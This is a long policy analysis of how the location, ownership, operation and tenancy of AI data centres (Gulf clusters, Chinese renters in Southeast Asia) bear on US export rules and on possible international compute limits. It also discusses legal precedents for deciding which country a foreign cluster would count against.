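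Microsoft also owns part of G42. It invested $1.5 billion in the company in 2024, and its president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board, according to Semafor's *Microsoft expands in UAE with $15.2B in investment* (2025). A rule that assigned G42's clusters to the UAE would therefore cover a company with an American shareholder and an American board member. A rule based on shareholding would need a threshold for how large a stake counts.

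Humain's plans show how many companies can stand between the owner of a data center and its users. Humain is developing a site at Oxagon, an industrial zone on the Red Sea, with DataVolt, a Saudi company that will own and operate it. Nebius, a cloud company based in Amsterdam, has signed a preliminary agreement to take up to 50 of the first 100 megawatts, starting in late 2027. Nebius rents out computing capacity, so a developer who trains a model there may be a customer of Nebius rather than of Humain or DataVolt. EnterpriseAM calls Nebius the project's first international anchor customer, and Humain hopes such contracts will persuade outside investors to fund more construction.

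AWS would deploy and manage up to 150,000 Nvidia processors in Riyadh, in a zone built for training and running models. xAI plans a site of more than 500 megawatts with Humain, where it would train and run its Grok models. If both projects go ahead, most of the compute on Humain's sites could serve American companies. For now, the named foreign tenant is Adobe, which uses Humain's machines to caption its regional data.

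Several parties can therefore stop a Gulf cluster from working. The host government can cut the power, the operator can close a tenant's account, and the US government can refuse to license replacement chips. The tenant can also leave and take its model with it. But the two governments and the operator do not necessarily know what the tenant is doing with the chips.

### The terms of the American licences

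The published terms are short. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce, the UAE would take strict measures against *diversion*, the transfer of chips or access to anyone the United States has not approved. The two governments would strengthen checks on customers' identities. The campus would reserve its compute for American *hyperscalers* (the largest cloud companies) and approved cloud providers. The White House added a condition that the UAE build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE.

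The statement on the 35,000 chips mentions "rigorous security and reporting requirements" for both G42 and Humain. Microsoft describes the safeguards behind its 2025 licence as updated and stringent. An outsider could not tell from either description what an inspector could ask to see.

According to Reuters, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China in return for the chips, and to invest in the American data centres of Stargate, the joint venture between OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank. Under a draft agreement reported in May 2025, the UAE could import up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies operating there. If those terms were adopted, G42's first approval used about a third of its annual share. Al Otaiba has spoken of safeguards "under joint oversight" with the United States, in Ata's paraphrase, without explaining who oversees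 what.

Only American and approved providers can rent from the campus's operator, but the rule doesn't stop them from serving Emirati users. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, has said that the finished cluster could connect every government agency and commercial institution in the UAE to the most advanced models. Emirati users would then reach the chips through an American company, which could in principle see who was using them and for how long.

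In January 2026 the Middle East Institute, a think tank in Washington, urged the Commerce Department to publish its security requirements for G42 and Humain, arguing that this would show other governments more clearly how to qualify. Publication would also help anyone who wanted to turn the licences into an international rule. The published Gulf terms leave open whether American officials may enter the data centres, whereas the agreements that let Soviet inspectors into Western Europe specified how many minutes Italy had to approve a flight.

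Washington's strongest means of enforcement is probably its ability to withhold future chip shipments. Both Gulf governments need American approval for advanced chips, according to The National, and AI chips go out of date within a few years, so a host that broke the terms would soon fall behind. But withholding new chips would not stop the ones already running, and a host that wanted those for one urgent training run might accept losing future shipments.

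### Who defends a data centre?

On 1 March 2026, in the first days of the war between Iran and the United States and Israel, Iranian drones struck two AWS data centres in the UAE. Another drone landed near an AWS site in Bahrain and damaged it, according to AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE* reports that the Uptime Institute, which sets standards for data centres, called the strikes the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscaler.

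AWS divides each of its regions into zones with separate power and cooling, so the others can take over if one fails. The drones knocked out two of the three zones in the UAE at once. Several large Emirati banks and Careem, a taxi and delivery company, reported disruption. AWS told its customers in the region to move their work elsewhere.

Most of them managed to do so. But in September, *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas 2026) reported that AWS had given up on recovering data stored only in one of the Emirati zones, and that its Bahrain region was effectively offline. Customers lost their data unless they had copies in other countries, and even those with copies lost time. An AI developer in a similar position could restore a trained model from a backup in minutes, but it might need months to find another cluster large enough to continue a training run.

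Amazon could not have stopped the drones. Its sites have guards, fences, cameras and alarms, but AP notes that these are meant to keep out intruders and would not stop a missile. That leaves air defence to the host country's armed forces and any allies stationed nearby. Khazna's data centres in the UAE kept running throughout, though it's impossible to tell how much this was due to protection, luck or Iran's choice of targets.

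Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps said it had chosen the Bahrain site because AWS ran work for the American military there. AWS declined to comment. An Air Force contractor said that the more sensitive government work stays in facilities inside the United States, but that some contractors' data may have been at the damaged sites. Bahrain was thus attacked over a foreign tenant's alleged activity in a foreign company's building, and outsiders could not verify the claim. Turkey had faced a similar danger in 1962 because it hosted Jupiter missiles, but the purpose of those missiles was widely known.

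In April the Iranian armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target and showed a map of the site. Two people told Reuters that the location was correct. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and had been attacked. Being near the base may give the cluster better air defences, but it also places the cluster next to an existing Iranian target.

The UAE then began to redesign the campus, six people familiar with the matter told Reuters in September. They said the first phase would stay where it was, with added protection, and the remaining four gigawatts would probably go to several sites around the country. Officials were considering underground buildings, and halls inside mountains for military and other sensitive data. The plans also included missile and drone interceptors, jamming equipment and blast-resistant concrete. G42 said that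 work was "progressing as planned" and that it continually reviewed the details.

Spreading compute across several sites is more expensive, because each needs its own grid connection, cooling and backup power. It also reduces performance, because a large training run works best with all its chips close together. A treaty would be harder to apply as well. Inspectors could watch one desert campus fairly easily, but they would need access to far more places if the compute were in a dozen buildings, and satellite images would show little of any inside a mountain.

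The threat has continued. In October 2026 Mohsen Rezaei, a former commander of the Revolutionary Guards, warned that data centres across the region could become targets if the conflict resumed, according to The National. That month a Houthi attack on Riyadh's airport killed at least 13 people, and Saudi Arabia postponed the investment conference at which Humain's chief executive was due to speak. Khaleej Times' *UAE’s AI build-out depends on a united approach* (2026) reports that in November Mohamed Al Kuwaiti, who heads the UAE government's cyber security, called for securing data centres as "sovereign assets" from the first design drawing. A government that uses its own interceptors to defend a cluster will probably expect some say in what happens inside it, whoever owns the chips.

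### Chinese tenants in Southeast Asia

Washington negotiated the Gulf arrangements with the host governments and used its licences to choose the tenants. In Southeast Asia, Chinese companies have rented advanced American chips without any such agreement. *The Wall Street Journal* traced one case in November 2025 from the manufacturer to the user:

1. Nvidia sold the chips to Aivres, a server maker in California. A Chinese company on an American trade blacklist, Inspur, owned about a third of Aivres, but the blacklist did not cover Aivres itself.
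2. Aivres sold 32 racks of servers for about $100 million to Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison, an Indonesian telecoms company. The racks held about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell processors, or nearly 6,000 H100-equivalents.
3. Indosat put them in a data centre in Jakarta.
4. INF Tech, a start-up in Shanghai, rented them.

Each step seems to have been legal. American rules at the time restricted selling such chips to China, but they did not generally stop a Chinese company from renting them in a third country, as long as it wasn't working for the Chinese military.

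This cluster was in Indonesia and belonged to Indosat, an Indonesian company whose main shareholders were from Qatar and Hong Kong. It used American chips and had a Chinese tenant. A cap on compute within China and the United States would not have covered it.

The Jakarta cluster was small compared with the Gulf projects, with less than a tenth of the processors in G42's first approval. Chinese companies had other clusters in the region, but nobody has a reliable total. Indosat had a commercial reason to keep INF Tech as a customer, because it had lined up the start-up before paying for the servers.

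A tenant does not need a fast connection to its cluster. Earlier in 2025 the same newspaper described four engineers who flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives. The drives held training data that would have taken months to send over the internet. Their employer had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre, and the engineers planned to take the results back to China. If Malaysia had closed the data centre a week after they left, the company would still have had the model it trained there, though it would have needed somewhere else to train the next one.

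## What limits on the location of AI compute have governments tried?

The United States wrote the most detailed limits so far on where AI compute may be located. In January 2025 it published quotas on AI chips for most of the world's countries, and it required American companies that wanted a global permit to keep at least half of their AI computing power at home. It abandoned these limits in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. The rule that replaced them in November 2026 mostly restricts who may use American chips abroad.

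Both rules came from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that decides which goods need a licence for export. Neither was an agreement with another country.

### Quotas for countries and companies

BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the Diffusion Rule, sorted countries into three tiers. Finance News Network's *Trump to scrap Biden-era AI chip export curbs* gives the rough numbers:

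- **Top tier:** 17 close allies and Taiwan, which could buy without a cap.
- **Middle tier:** about 120 other countries, including the Gulf states, which faced caps.
- **Bottom tier:** China, Macau, Russia, Iran and other countries under an American arms embargo, which could not buy the chips at all.

A country in the middle tier could import chips with a combined *total processing performance* (TPP) of 790 million over a set period, or about 50,000 high-end chips, according to the law firm Perkins Coie. Its government could double the cap by making an arrangement with the US government.

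TPP, BIS's own unit, is a chip's peak speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it works with. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) lists an H100 at 15,832 TPP and Nvidia's newer B300 at about 54,000. A B300 would therefore have used as much of a country's cap as 3.4 H100s, although it is only about 2.5 times as fast as an H100 at the arithmetic used in training.

Companies could also apply for a status that let them import chips without a licence for each shipment. *Universal* status was for companies with headquarters in the United States or the top tier, and another version was for companies from other countries whose governments had an arrangement with Washington. Universal status came with geographic limits, which BIS set out in an annex to the regulations. A company with this status could put no more than 25 per cent of its AI computing power outside the top tier,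 and no more than 7 per cent in any one country outside it. An American company also had to keep at least half of its total AI computing power in the United States.

Suppose that an American company owned 1,000,000 H100-equivalents, some of them in the United States and the rest abroad:

- At least 500,000 had to be in the United States.
- Up to 500,000 could be abroad, all of them in allied countries such as Britain or Japan if the company liked.
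- No more than 250,000 could be outside the top tier.
- No more than 70,000 could be in any single country outside the top tier, such as the United Arab Emirates (UAE).

The company would have needed at least four middle-tier countries to use its whole allowance of 250,000, because each could hold at most 70,000. It could have put 70,000 each in the UAE, India and Brazil, and 40,000 in Malaysia. A French company of the same size would have had the same limits outside the top tier but would not have had to keep any in the United States, so the rule was stricter for American companies than for competitors from allied countries.

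The limits were shares of a company's total compute, and the total itself was not capped, so a company that built more at home could also build more abroad. To go from 70,000 H100-equivalents in the UAE to 100,000, the American company would have needed about 1.43 million altogether, which meant installing roughly 400,000 more elsewhere. This was probably an attraction for the US government, because each large project in the Gulf would have required much larger ones in the United States or allied countries.

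### What counted, and what the chips could do

BIS counted a company's chips by ownership, including chips owned by its parent companies and subsidiaries. If OpenAI rented a cluster in Abu Dhabi from G42, the chips would not have counted toward OpenAI's 7 per cent limit. They would still have needed permission to enter the UAE, through G42's own status, a licence or the country's cap.

The annex restricted training separately. Without special permission, a company with either status could not train the most advanced closed models outside the top tier. Closed models are those whose developers do not publish the *weights*, the numbers a model learns in training. The company also could not rent out chips for such training to a company from outside the top tier, wherever the chips were. It could run these models for customers. It could also do *fine-tuning*, which adapts a finished model with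 further training, if this took no more than a quarter of the computation used in the original training.

A company could store the weights outside the top tier only in a secure facility that a company from the top tier owned or operated, and never in an embargoed country. For example, Microsoft could have stored a model in its own data centre in the UAE and served customers from there, but it would have needed permission to train the model in the same building.

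The reporting rules resembled arms control. Every 1 February and 1 August, a company had to tell BIS how many chips of each type it had at each site, and how many it had lost, moved or resold. A company with universal status also had to give 60 days' notice before using that status to move chips between countries. BIS could audit records and buildings. The security rules banned windows in server rooms and required either a round-the-clock guard patrol or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time. These terms were much more specific than anything the US government has published about its Gulf licences.

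### Why the rule failed

BIS justified the rule mainly by what future models might do. It cited American intelligence assessments that AI could support cyberattacks and military operations, and could help people without specialist training develop chemical or biological weapons. It also expected large benefits if trustworthy companies ran the same models under secure conditions. The tiers were meant to allow these benefits while preventing misuse, by keeping most of the largest clusters in countries that the US government trusted and requiring approved companies elsewhere to secure their clusters.

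Companies and allies objected to the rule, as did the countries facing caps. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told the Senate that the rule had signaled to 120 nations that they "couldn't necessarily count on us" for AI, according to ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*. The European Commission complained that the rule would damage relations with dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status". Poland, for example, was in the middle tier and Germany in the top one, though both belong to the European Union's single market. Ken Glueck, an Oracle executive, pointed out that the rule put Israel and Yemen in the same tier.

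Chipmakers also warned that customers who could not get enough American chips would buy Chinese ones. Seven Republican senators made the same argument in April 2025. Because the rule never operated, nobody knows how many customers would have switched. According to Capacity Media's *US eases AI chip exports for allies, cracks down on Huawei hardware*, users had reportedly complained that Huawei's chips were poor at exchanging data with each other, which matters a great deal for training. Switching in 2025 would therefore have been hard for anyone who wanted to train a large model. But a cap that lasted for years would have given dozens of governments a reason to help a competitor improve.

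On 13 May 2025 BIS announced that it was withdrawing the rule and would not enforce it. The administration planned to negotiate access with one government at a time instead of setting caps for every country. Hours after the announcement, Nvidia and AMD announced large sales to Saudi Arabia, whose projects would have been subject to the middle-tier limits. That November, Washington approved 35,000 GB300s for G42. Those chips total at least 1.89 billion TPP, more than even the doubled cap of 1.58 billion for the whole UAE.

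For the next 18 months, the rule remained in US regulations, but the government neither applied it nor adopted a general replacement. Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) describes guidance that BIS issued on the day of the withdrawal, including advice to exporters on spotting buyers who might pass chips on to someone else. For example, BIS suggested that exporters look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts.

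In January 2026 BIS began to consider licences to sell Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China case by case, according to its *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). The text in the Federal Register limits shipments of each product to China and Macau to half the number shipped to customers in the United States, whereas the Diffusion Rule had limited where each company's chips could go. By late 2026 Nvidia said it had stopped selling licensed H200s to China.

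### How American law follows a chip abroad

A country can normally regulate goods that leave its own ports, but most advanced AI chips never pass through an American port because they are made in Taiwan. The United States claims authority over them through the *foreign direct product rule*, which can apply American export law to a product made entirely in another country if American technology, software or equipment was used to make it. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* explains that the rule can cover a product even if it has no American parts and never enters the United States.

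Here is how the law would follow one Nvidia chip:

1. Nvidia designs the chip in California, and a factory in Taiwan makes it using American software and equipment. American export law covers the chip from this point on.
2. A server maker in Taiwan sells it to a data centre in Malaysia. The law calls this a *re-export*, and the seller may need an American licence.
3. The data centre sells the chip to a company in China. This is another re-export, and the Malaysian seller needs a licence even though it has no presence in the United States.
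4. If the data centre instead sells the chip to a Chinese company's subsidiary across town, the law calls it an *in-country transfer*. The seller again needs a licence.

Under a separate test, foreign products that contain American parts generally fall under American law if those parts make up at least 25 per cent of the product, or 10 per cent if it is going to a country under sanctions, according to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Sweeping Additional Restrictions On Semiconductors And Advanced Computing*.

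American export controls reach further into other countries than any missile treaty did. They apply to a chip in Kuala Lumpur without Malaysia's consent, whereas Italy had agreed to admit the Soviet inspectors who visited the missile base at Comiso. But the US Bureau of Industry and Security can't send police to Malaysia. It can fine companies, refuse future licences and blacklist buyers, and these penalties work as long as the companies and buyers need American chips.

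### Why renting was different

The foreign direct product rule controls transfers of chips, but a customer who rents computing power never receives one. When the Shanghai start-up INF Tech rented a cluster in Jakarta, the hardware stayed there. BIS had long advised that renting out computing capacity was not an export, because the provider sent the customer no goods, software or technology. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) notes that cloud companies had relied on this view for nearly twenty years.

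In October 2023 BIS required a licence to export advanced chips anywhere in the world "for an entity" headquartered in China. It was unclear whether this covered chips in Malaysia that a Malaysian company owned and rented to a Chinese one. Many companies apparently assumed that it did not. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips, partly to serve Chinese renters and probably partly because some of the chips were sent on to China.

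On 31 May, guidance from BIS (2026) confirmed that companies still needed licences to export chips to Chinese-owned companies abroad. As the law firm Greenberg Traurig explains, exports to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore or the UAE need the same licence as exports to its parent in China. The guidance let legitimate data centres keep using the chips they already had until further notice.

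Congress had meanwhile tried to deal directly with renting. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS license and punish remote access, as it already can exports, re-exports and in-country transfers. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. Two Republican and two Democratic senators introduced a companion bill, but the Senate had not passed it by mid-November.

A narrower bill, the Cloud Security Act, followed in June. Under it, cloud providers could voluntarily tell the Commerce Department about suspected misuse by foreign adversaries, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). A provider earning good money from a suspicious customer could stay silent, so the bill would help most with providers that already wanted to report.

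In early December, congressional leaders agreed to attach three other chip bills to the annual defence bill, according to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The bills deal with chip sales to China, chipmaking equipment, and tracking which country a chip ends up in. Eastland does not name the Remote Access Security Act among them. If that act has not passed by the time the next Congress meets in January 2027, its sponsors will have to start again. Democrats will control both chambers, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), but chip controls have support in both parties.

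### The remote access rule of November 2026

On 19 November 2026, without waiting for the law, BIS published a rule called "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors", which also formally repealed the Diffusion Rule. The new rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a foreign data centre if the supplier knows the centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another embargoed country.

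Twelve million TPP is about 758 H100s, or 95 ordinary servers with eight chips each. INF Tech's Jakarta cluster has roughly 83 million TPP, nearly seven times the threshold. A supplier repeating the deal would now need a licence. BIS reviews applications case by case, so it could still approve one.

The rule leaves most of the checking to the seller. In the Jakarta case, Aivres, the server maker, would have to ask Indosat who its customers were and whether anyone in China owned or controlled them. If Indosat refused to answer, American law would presume that Aivres knew about the Chinese tenant, unless Aivres could resolve the doubt before shipping. The seller also has to check whether any tenant from an unrestricted country trains or provides models for a Chinese company.

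An operator can break the rule without moving any machines. If a data centre in Malaysia replaces an Australian tenant with a Chinese one above the threshold, BIS treats the change of use as an in-country transfer, for which the operator needs a licence. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) points out that chips already abroad can come under the rule this way. Operators who already had such tenants got 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence.

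Data centres count as one if a network links them so that they work as a single resource. This stops an operator from avoiding the threshold by listing one large cluster as ten small ones. A Chinese company could apparently still rent 700 H100s from each of five unconnected operators and stay under the threshold everywhere, but it could not use the 3,500 chips efficiently for one training run. The threshold is low enough that splitting chips this way is more useful for running models than for training large ones.

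Unlike the Diffusion Rule, the new rule does not distinguish between training and running a model. It avoids Admiral Moorer's problem with aircraft that had two uses by covering nearly all uses of the chips. The exception is for systems that only recommend products or content to users, such as those of online shops and social media companies, and the exporter has to report the arrangement to BIS. But the same chips could presumably train a language model at other times, so Moorer's problem remains for any operator that relies on the exception.

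The rule applies to exports and to foreign data centres, so it doesn't cover a Chinese company that rents 10,000 chips in Virginia. A rule meant only to limit how much compute Chinese companies can use would cover that too, but the law gives BIS power over exports. Still, American authorities can subpoena a data centre in Virginia, which they can't easily do with one in Jakarta.

BIS also argues that the older 2023 rule already covered some rentals, because it treated chips as "for" a Chinese company if that company used more than half of a data centre's computing capacity. By that reading, if INF Tech used that much in Jakarta, the exporter would have needed a licence in 2025 for a deal that seemed legal at the time. BIS has told companies in this position that they should report themselves.

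BIS's authority to do all this is uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed the new power. A company challenging the rule could use this against BIS. BIS could answer that it still regulates the movement and use of chips, which the existing law covers, but this answer is weaker when the only change is in who rents the chips.

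### What remains of the location limits

The new rule removed the limits of 25, 7 and 50 per cent. It also removed the control on model weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). An American company with a million H100-equivalents no longer has to keep half of them in the United States. It still needs licences to build in some countries, but there is no general limit on how much of its compute can be abroad.

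Some US export rules still depend on the destination. According to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), BIS already required a licence to export advanced chips to about 40 countries, and it added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because it saw a high risk that buyers there would pass chips on. American companies can send chips to their own data centres in these five countries without a licence if the supplier reports every month. Shipments to the UAE also need a licence unless every party has prior approval, according to Holland & Knight. These rules limit who can receive chips in a country, but they set no published ceiling on how many chips the country can have.

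Washington is also putting pressure on host countries. The Commerce Department said it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion and might respond with import restrictions or blacklistings, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). In the same month, Malaysia's trade minister said that Malaysian data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. They could still take any tenant that Malaysian law allows, but the government would have its own record of the chips in the country, which it does not have to share with Washington.

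### Limits on others and limits between rivals

The Diffusion Rule's 50 per cent limit looks a little like START I's basing ban, because a government was restricting where its own companies could put their chips. But China could not have relied on it. Companies would have reported their chip counts to BIS, and China would have had no right to see them. BIS could also change the limit at any time, and it dropped the limit by announcement after four months, whereas leaving the INF Treaty required six months' notice.

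Chinese companies had strong commercial reasons to look for gaps in the American rules, and China's government had no duty to stop them or to answer questions about a cluster in Jakarta. Under an agreement between the two countries, Beijing would have promised to restrain its companies, as Moscow promised to keep its missiles at home. It would also have expected Washington to accept the same limit.

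A government acting alone can move much faster than one negotiating a treaty, and it does not have to offer its rival anything. The United States wrote a worldwide rule without asking Indonesia or China, whereas START I took nine years to negotiate. But the rule depends on American control of the chip supply. If Chinese factories made enough good AI chips for export, a data centre in Malaysia could serve Chinese tenants without using American technology, and BIS would have little power over it. A limit that the United States and China had both accepted could cover Chinese chips as well.

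Two rivals could not simply both adopt the Diffusion Rule's percentages, because the rule counted only chips that a company owned. An American company that owns large clusters in the Gulf would soon reach the limits, while a Chinese company that owns its chips at home and rents thousands more in Southeast Asia would report no compute abroad.

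## Which state would a foreign-sited cluster count against?

International law doesn't settle which country's limit a foreign cluster would count against. Several governments can have a legal claim to regulate the same cluster, so an agreement capping compute would need an *attribution rule* to assign each cluster to a country's total. The missile treaties hardly needed one, because the government that owned a missile also operated it. A cluster in the Gulf can have an Emirati owner, an American operator and a tenant from a third country.

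### Making rules for conduct abroad

*Jurisdiction* is a state's legal authority to regulate people and events. It usually rests on territory, nationality or effects, and a single cluster in Abu Dhabi could involve all of these:

- Territory: the UAE can regulate the cluster because it stands on Emirati soil.
- Nationality: the United States can regulate Oracle's work there because Oracle is an American company.
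- Effects: if someone used the cluster to attack hospital computers in Japan, Japan could prosecute them for the damage in Japan.

The classic case on how far this authority reaches began just before midnight on 2 August 1926, when the French mail steamer *Lotus* struck a Turkish coal ship, the *Boz-Kourt*, on the high seas a few miles off Lesbos. The Turkish ship broke in two and sank, and eight Turks died. The *Lotus* went on to Constantinople, where the police arrested Lieutenant Demons, the French officer who had been on watch, and the Turkish captain. A Turkish court sentenced Demons to 80 days in prison and a fine of 22 pounds.

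France argued that only French courts could try a man for what he had done aboard a French ship. The French and Turkish governments took the dispute to the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of today's International Court of Justice. The Permanent Court ruled in Turkey's favour in 1927.

Its judgment distinguishes enforcing a law abroad from making a law about conduct abroad. Unless a treaty or custom permits it, a state "may not exercise its power in any form in the territory of another State". Turkey could not have sent an officer aboard the *Lotus* on the high seas to take evidence. But a state may apply its own law, in its own courts, to things that happened elsewhere, unless a rule of international law forbids it. France could not show that such a rule existed. The court also noted that the collision had taken effect on a Turkish ship, which it treated like Turkish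 territory.

The judges split six to six and the president's casting vote decided the case, but the judgment had more support than the split suggests. Moore, the American judge, was one of the six dissenters, but in *Dissenting Opinion by Mr. Moore* he objected only to the article of the Turkish penal code behind the prosecution. He agreed that France had no exclusive right to try collision cases. Loder, in *Dissenting Opinion by M. Loder*, took the much stricter view that no national law can bind anyone outside the nation's territory. If his view had prevailed, the American rules that follow a chip to Malaysia would have no legal basis there. Later treaties reversed the result for collisions, and now only the ship's flag state or the officer's own country may prosecute, but the distinction between making rules and enforcing them remains.

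Washington could limit how many chips Oracle runs abroad and fine the company in the United States for exceeding the limit. But it could not send an official to count the chips in an Abu Dhabi cluster unless the UAE agreed.

A government can get around part of this restriction by making demands of companies at home. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American cloud companies must hand over data they control when a court orders it, even if the data is on a server in another country. Washington could use a similar law to demand usage records from an American operator in the Gulf. The host could respond by making it a crime to hand them over, as China already does when foreign courts or police seek data stored in China. The operator would then have to break one country's law or the other's.

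The effects link is less useful for a limit on compute. A cluster that merely exists abroad hasn't harmed anyone in Japan, so Japan would have to wait for an attack or argue that the danger itself is an effect. American courts have applied the effects principle since 1945 to foreign cartels that raise prices in the United States. Britain and other allies objected for decades, even though the harm in those cases had already happened.

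### What nationality does a company have?

A company's nationality is harder to determine than a person's. The best-known judgment on the subject is the International Court of Justice's *Barcelona Traction, Light and Power Company, Limited* (1970).

The company was founded in Toronto in 1911 to produce and sell electricity in Catalonia. Its Canadian and Spanish subsidiaries supplied most of the region's power by the time of the Spanish Civil War. According to Belgium, Belgians owned most of the shares. In 1948 a Spanish court declared the company bankrupt, and four years later the trustees sold the business to a new Spanish company. Belgium sued Spain on behalf of the shareholders.

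The court rejected the claim because Spain's alleged wrongs had injured the company, and the company was Canadian. It was incorporated under Canadian law and had its registered office in Canada. Normally, only Canada could bring a claim on its behalf, whoever owned the shares and wherever the power stations were.

If an AI agreement used this test, Microsoft could set up an Emirati subsidiary to own its chips in the UAE, and the chips would count as Emirati. A company could change a country's total with a few days of paperwork. In the Spanish case, the trustees in bankruptcy moved the head offices of two Canadian subsidiaries from Toronto to Barcelona by obtaining a decision, while the power stations stayed where they were.

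The judgment doesn't oblige anyone to use this test for compute, though. The question in 1970 was which government could complain about an injury to a company, and that may not be the government that must restrain it. The International Court of Justice also acknowledged that some states look at where a company is managed or who owns most of its shares. Investment treaties now define a company's nationality by its place of incorporation, its management, its controlling owners or some combination of these. The drafters of an AI agreement could also choose among these criteria.

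They could also look through a subsidiary to its parent. Courts already do this in exceptional cases, such as when someone has used a company to commit fraud or evade a legal obligation, and according to the judgment, international law allows it too. Governments went further in both world wars, seizing companies with enemy owners even when those companies were incorporated under the seizing government's own law. American chip rules routinely take account of a company's headquarters and ultimate parent, so they treat a Chinese company's Singaporean subsidiary as Chinese.

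A parent test doesn't work as well for joint ventures, which may have no single parent. Suppose an American and a Saudi company each own half of a business with 100,000 chips. An agreement could count all the chips against the country of whichever partner runs the business, or count 50,000 against each country. The even split is harder to manipulate on paper, but it could be quite wrong about who uses the chips, because the partners might have a contract that gives the American company all the computing time.

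### The same clusters under five rules

An invented example shows how much the choice of rule could matter. Countries A and B have agreed to limits of 900,000 H100-equivalents each. A has 800,000 at home and B has 500,000. Each country's firms own, operate and use its home clusters, which run on chips designed in that country.

Country H hasn't signed the agreement and has no limit. It hosts two clusters, both with chips that A's firms designed:

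- The North cluster has 200,000 H100-equivalents. A firm from H owns it and a firm from A operates it. Tenants from A use 75 per cent of it, and tenants from H use the rest.
- The South cluster has 100,000. A firm from A owns and operates it, and rents all of it to a tenant from B.

Here are the totals, in thousands of H100-equivalents:

| Attribution rule | A | B | H | A's position against its limit of 900 |
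|---|---|---|---|---|
| Territory | 800 | 500 | 300 | 100 below |
| Owner | 900 | 500 | 200 | exactly at the limit |
| Operator | 1,100 | 500 | 0 | 200 above |
| Tenant | 950 | 600 | 50 | 50 above |
| Chip origin | 1,100 | 500 | 0 | 200 above |

Every row adds up to 1,600 because each rule counts each chip once. But A is well within its limit under a territory rule and far over it under an operator rule, even though the machines and contracts are the same.

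A would presumably argue for counting chips by territory. B would probably argue for counting them by operator or origin, since either rule puts A over the limit and excludes the 100,000 chips that B rents. The Soviet Union and the United States had a similar argument over forward-based aircraft in 1969, when each proposed the definition of a strategic weapon that suited it.

### Counting by territory or by owner

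The easiest rule to apply is to count a cluster against the state where it is located. A data centre is large and stays in one place, the host's officials have the legal authority to enter it, and nobody has to read the contracts to decide which state it counts against. Nuclear safeguards mostly work this way.

Counting by location would let A's firms rent another million chips in H while A's total stayed at 800,000. Preventing this would require H, and every other country where a firm might build, to accept a limit too. Location is also a poor guide to who controls the machines. *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026), a paper on where to place AI computing work, cites studies in which a country's apparent control over the compute on its soil exceeded its actual control, because control also depends on ownership and supply chains. In the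 example, H's total is 300,000 chips, but tenants from H use only 50,000 of them.

A territory rule could also change how the parties treat foreign customers at home. If firms from B rented 50,000 chips inside A, those chips would count against A's limit. As A approached that limit, it would have a reason to evict the foreign firms and make room for its own developers. The United States might resist the rule because much of the world uses AI models that run there.

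An owner rule would count some of the computing power that a territorial rule misses. The South cluster would count against A because a firm from A owns it. Auditors already know how to check the invoices, loans and company accounts that record ownership, and ownership usually changes less often than tenancy. The American Diffusion Rule's country caps depended on where the chips were sent, but the rule used ownership to measure how much of a company's computing power was abroad.

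However, ownership is easy to rearrange. The firm from A could sell the South cluster to a bank in H and lease it back the same day. A's total would fall from 900,000 to 800,000, even though the same staff would still run the same machines for the same tenant. AI companies already have commercial reasons to do something like this, because a separate company that owns the chips can borrow against them. An agreement could count long leases as ownership, as some accounting rules do, but it would then have to set a minimum length, and firms would sign slightly shorter leases to avoid being counted.

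The owner rule also puts A's total at exactly 900,000, which looks like perfect compliance, even though A's firms operate 1,100,000 and its tenants use 950,000.

### Counting by operator or by tenant

The operator is usually the company that can control how a cluster is used. It can see how many chips each customer has, stop a job or close an account. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026), which looks at countries that want to be less dependent on others, similarly argues that operational control is what matters in practice, meaning the ability to observe a system, make decisions about it and carry out those decisions. A government can therefore influence the use of many clusters by regulating a few large cloud companies.

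This rule would disadvantage the United States, whose companies operate roughly half of the data-centre capacity in other countries. In the example, all 300,000 chips in H count against A, although tenants from B and H use half of them. B rents 100,000 of these chips, but none count against it.

A would want its firms to stop operating clusters for others. If a local company took over the North cluster, A's total would fall to 900,000, but A would lose its best source of information about what tenants do there. The new operator might hire the old one's engineers as consultants, which would make it unclear who is operating the cluster. OpenAI and Oracle share the operation of Stargate UAE, which G42 is building. An agreement would need a more exact test of who the operator is, such as who holds the administrator accounts that can start and stop jobs, though more than one party can hold those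 too.

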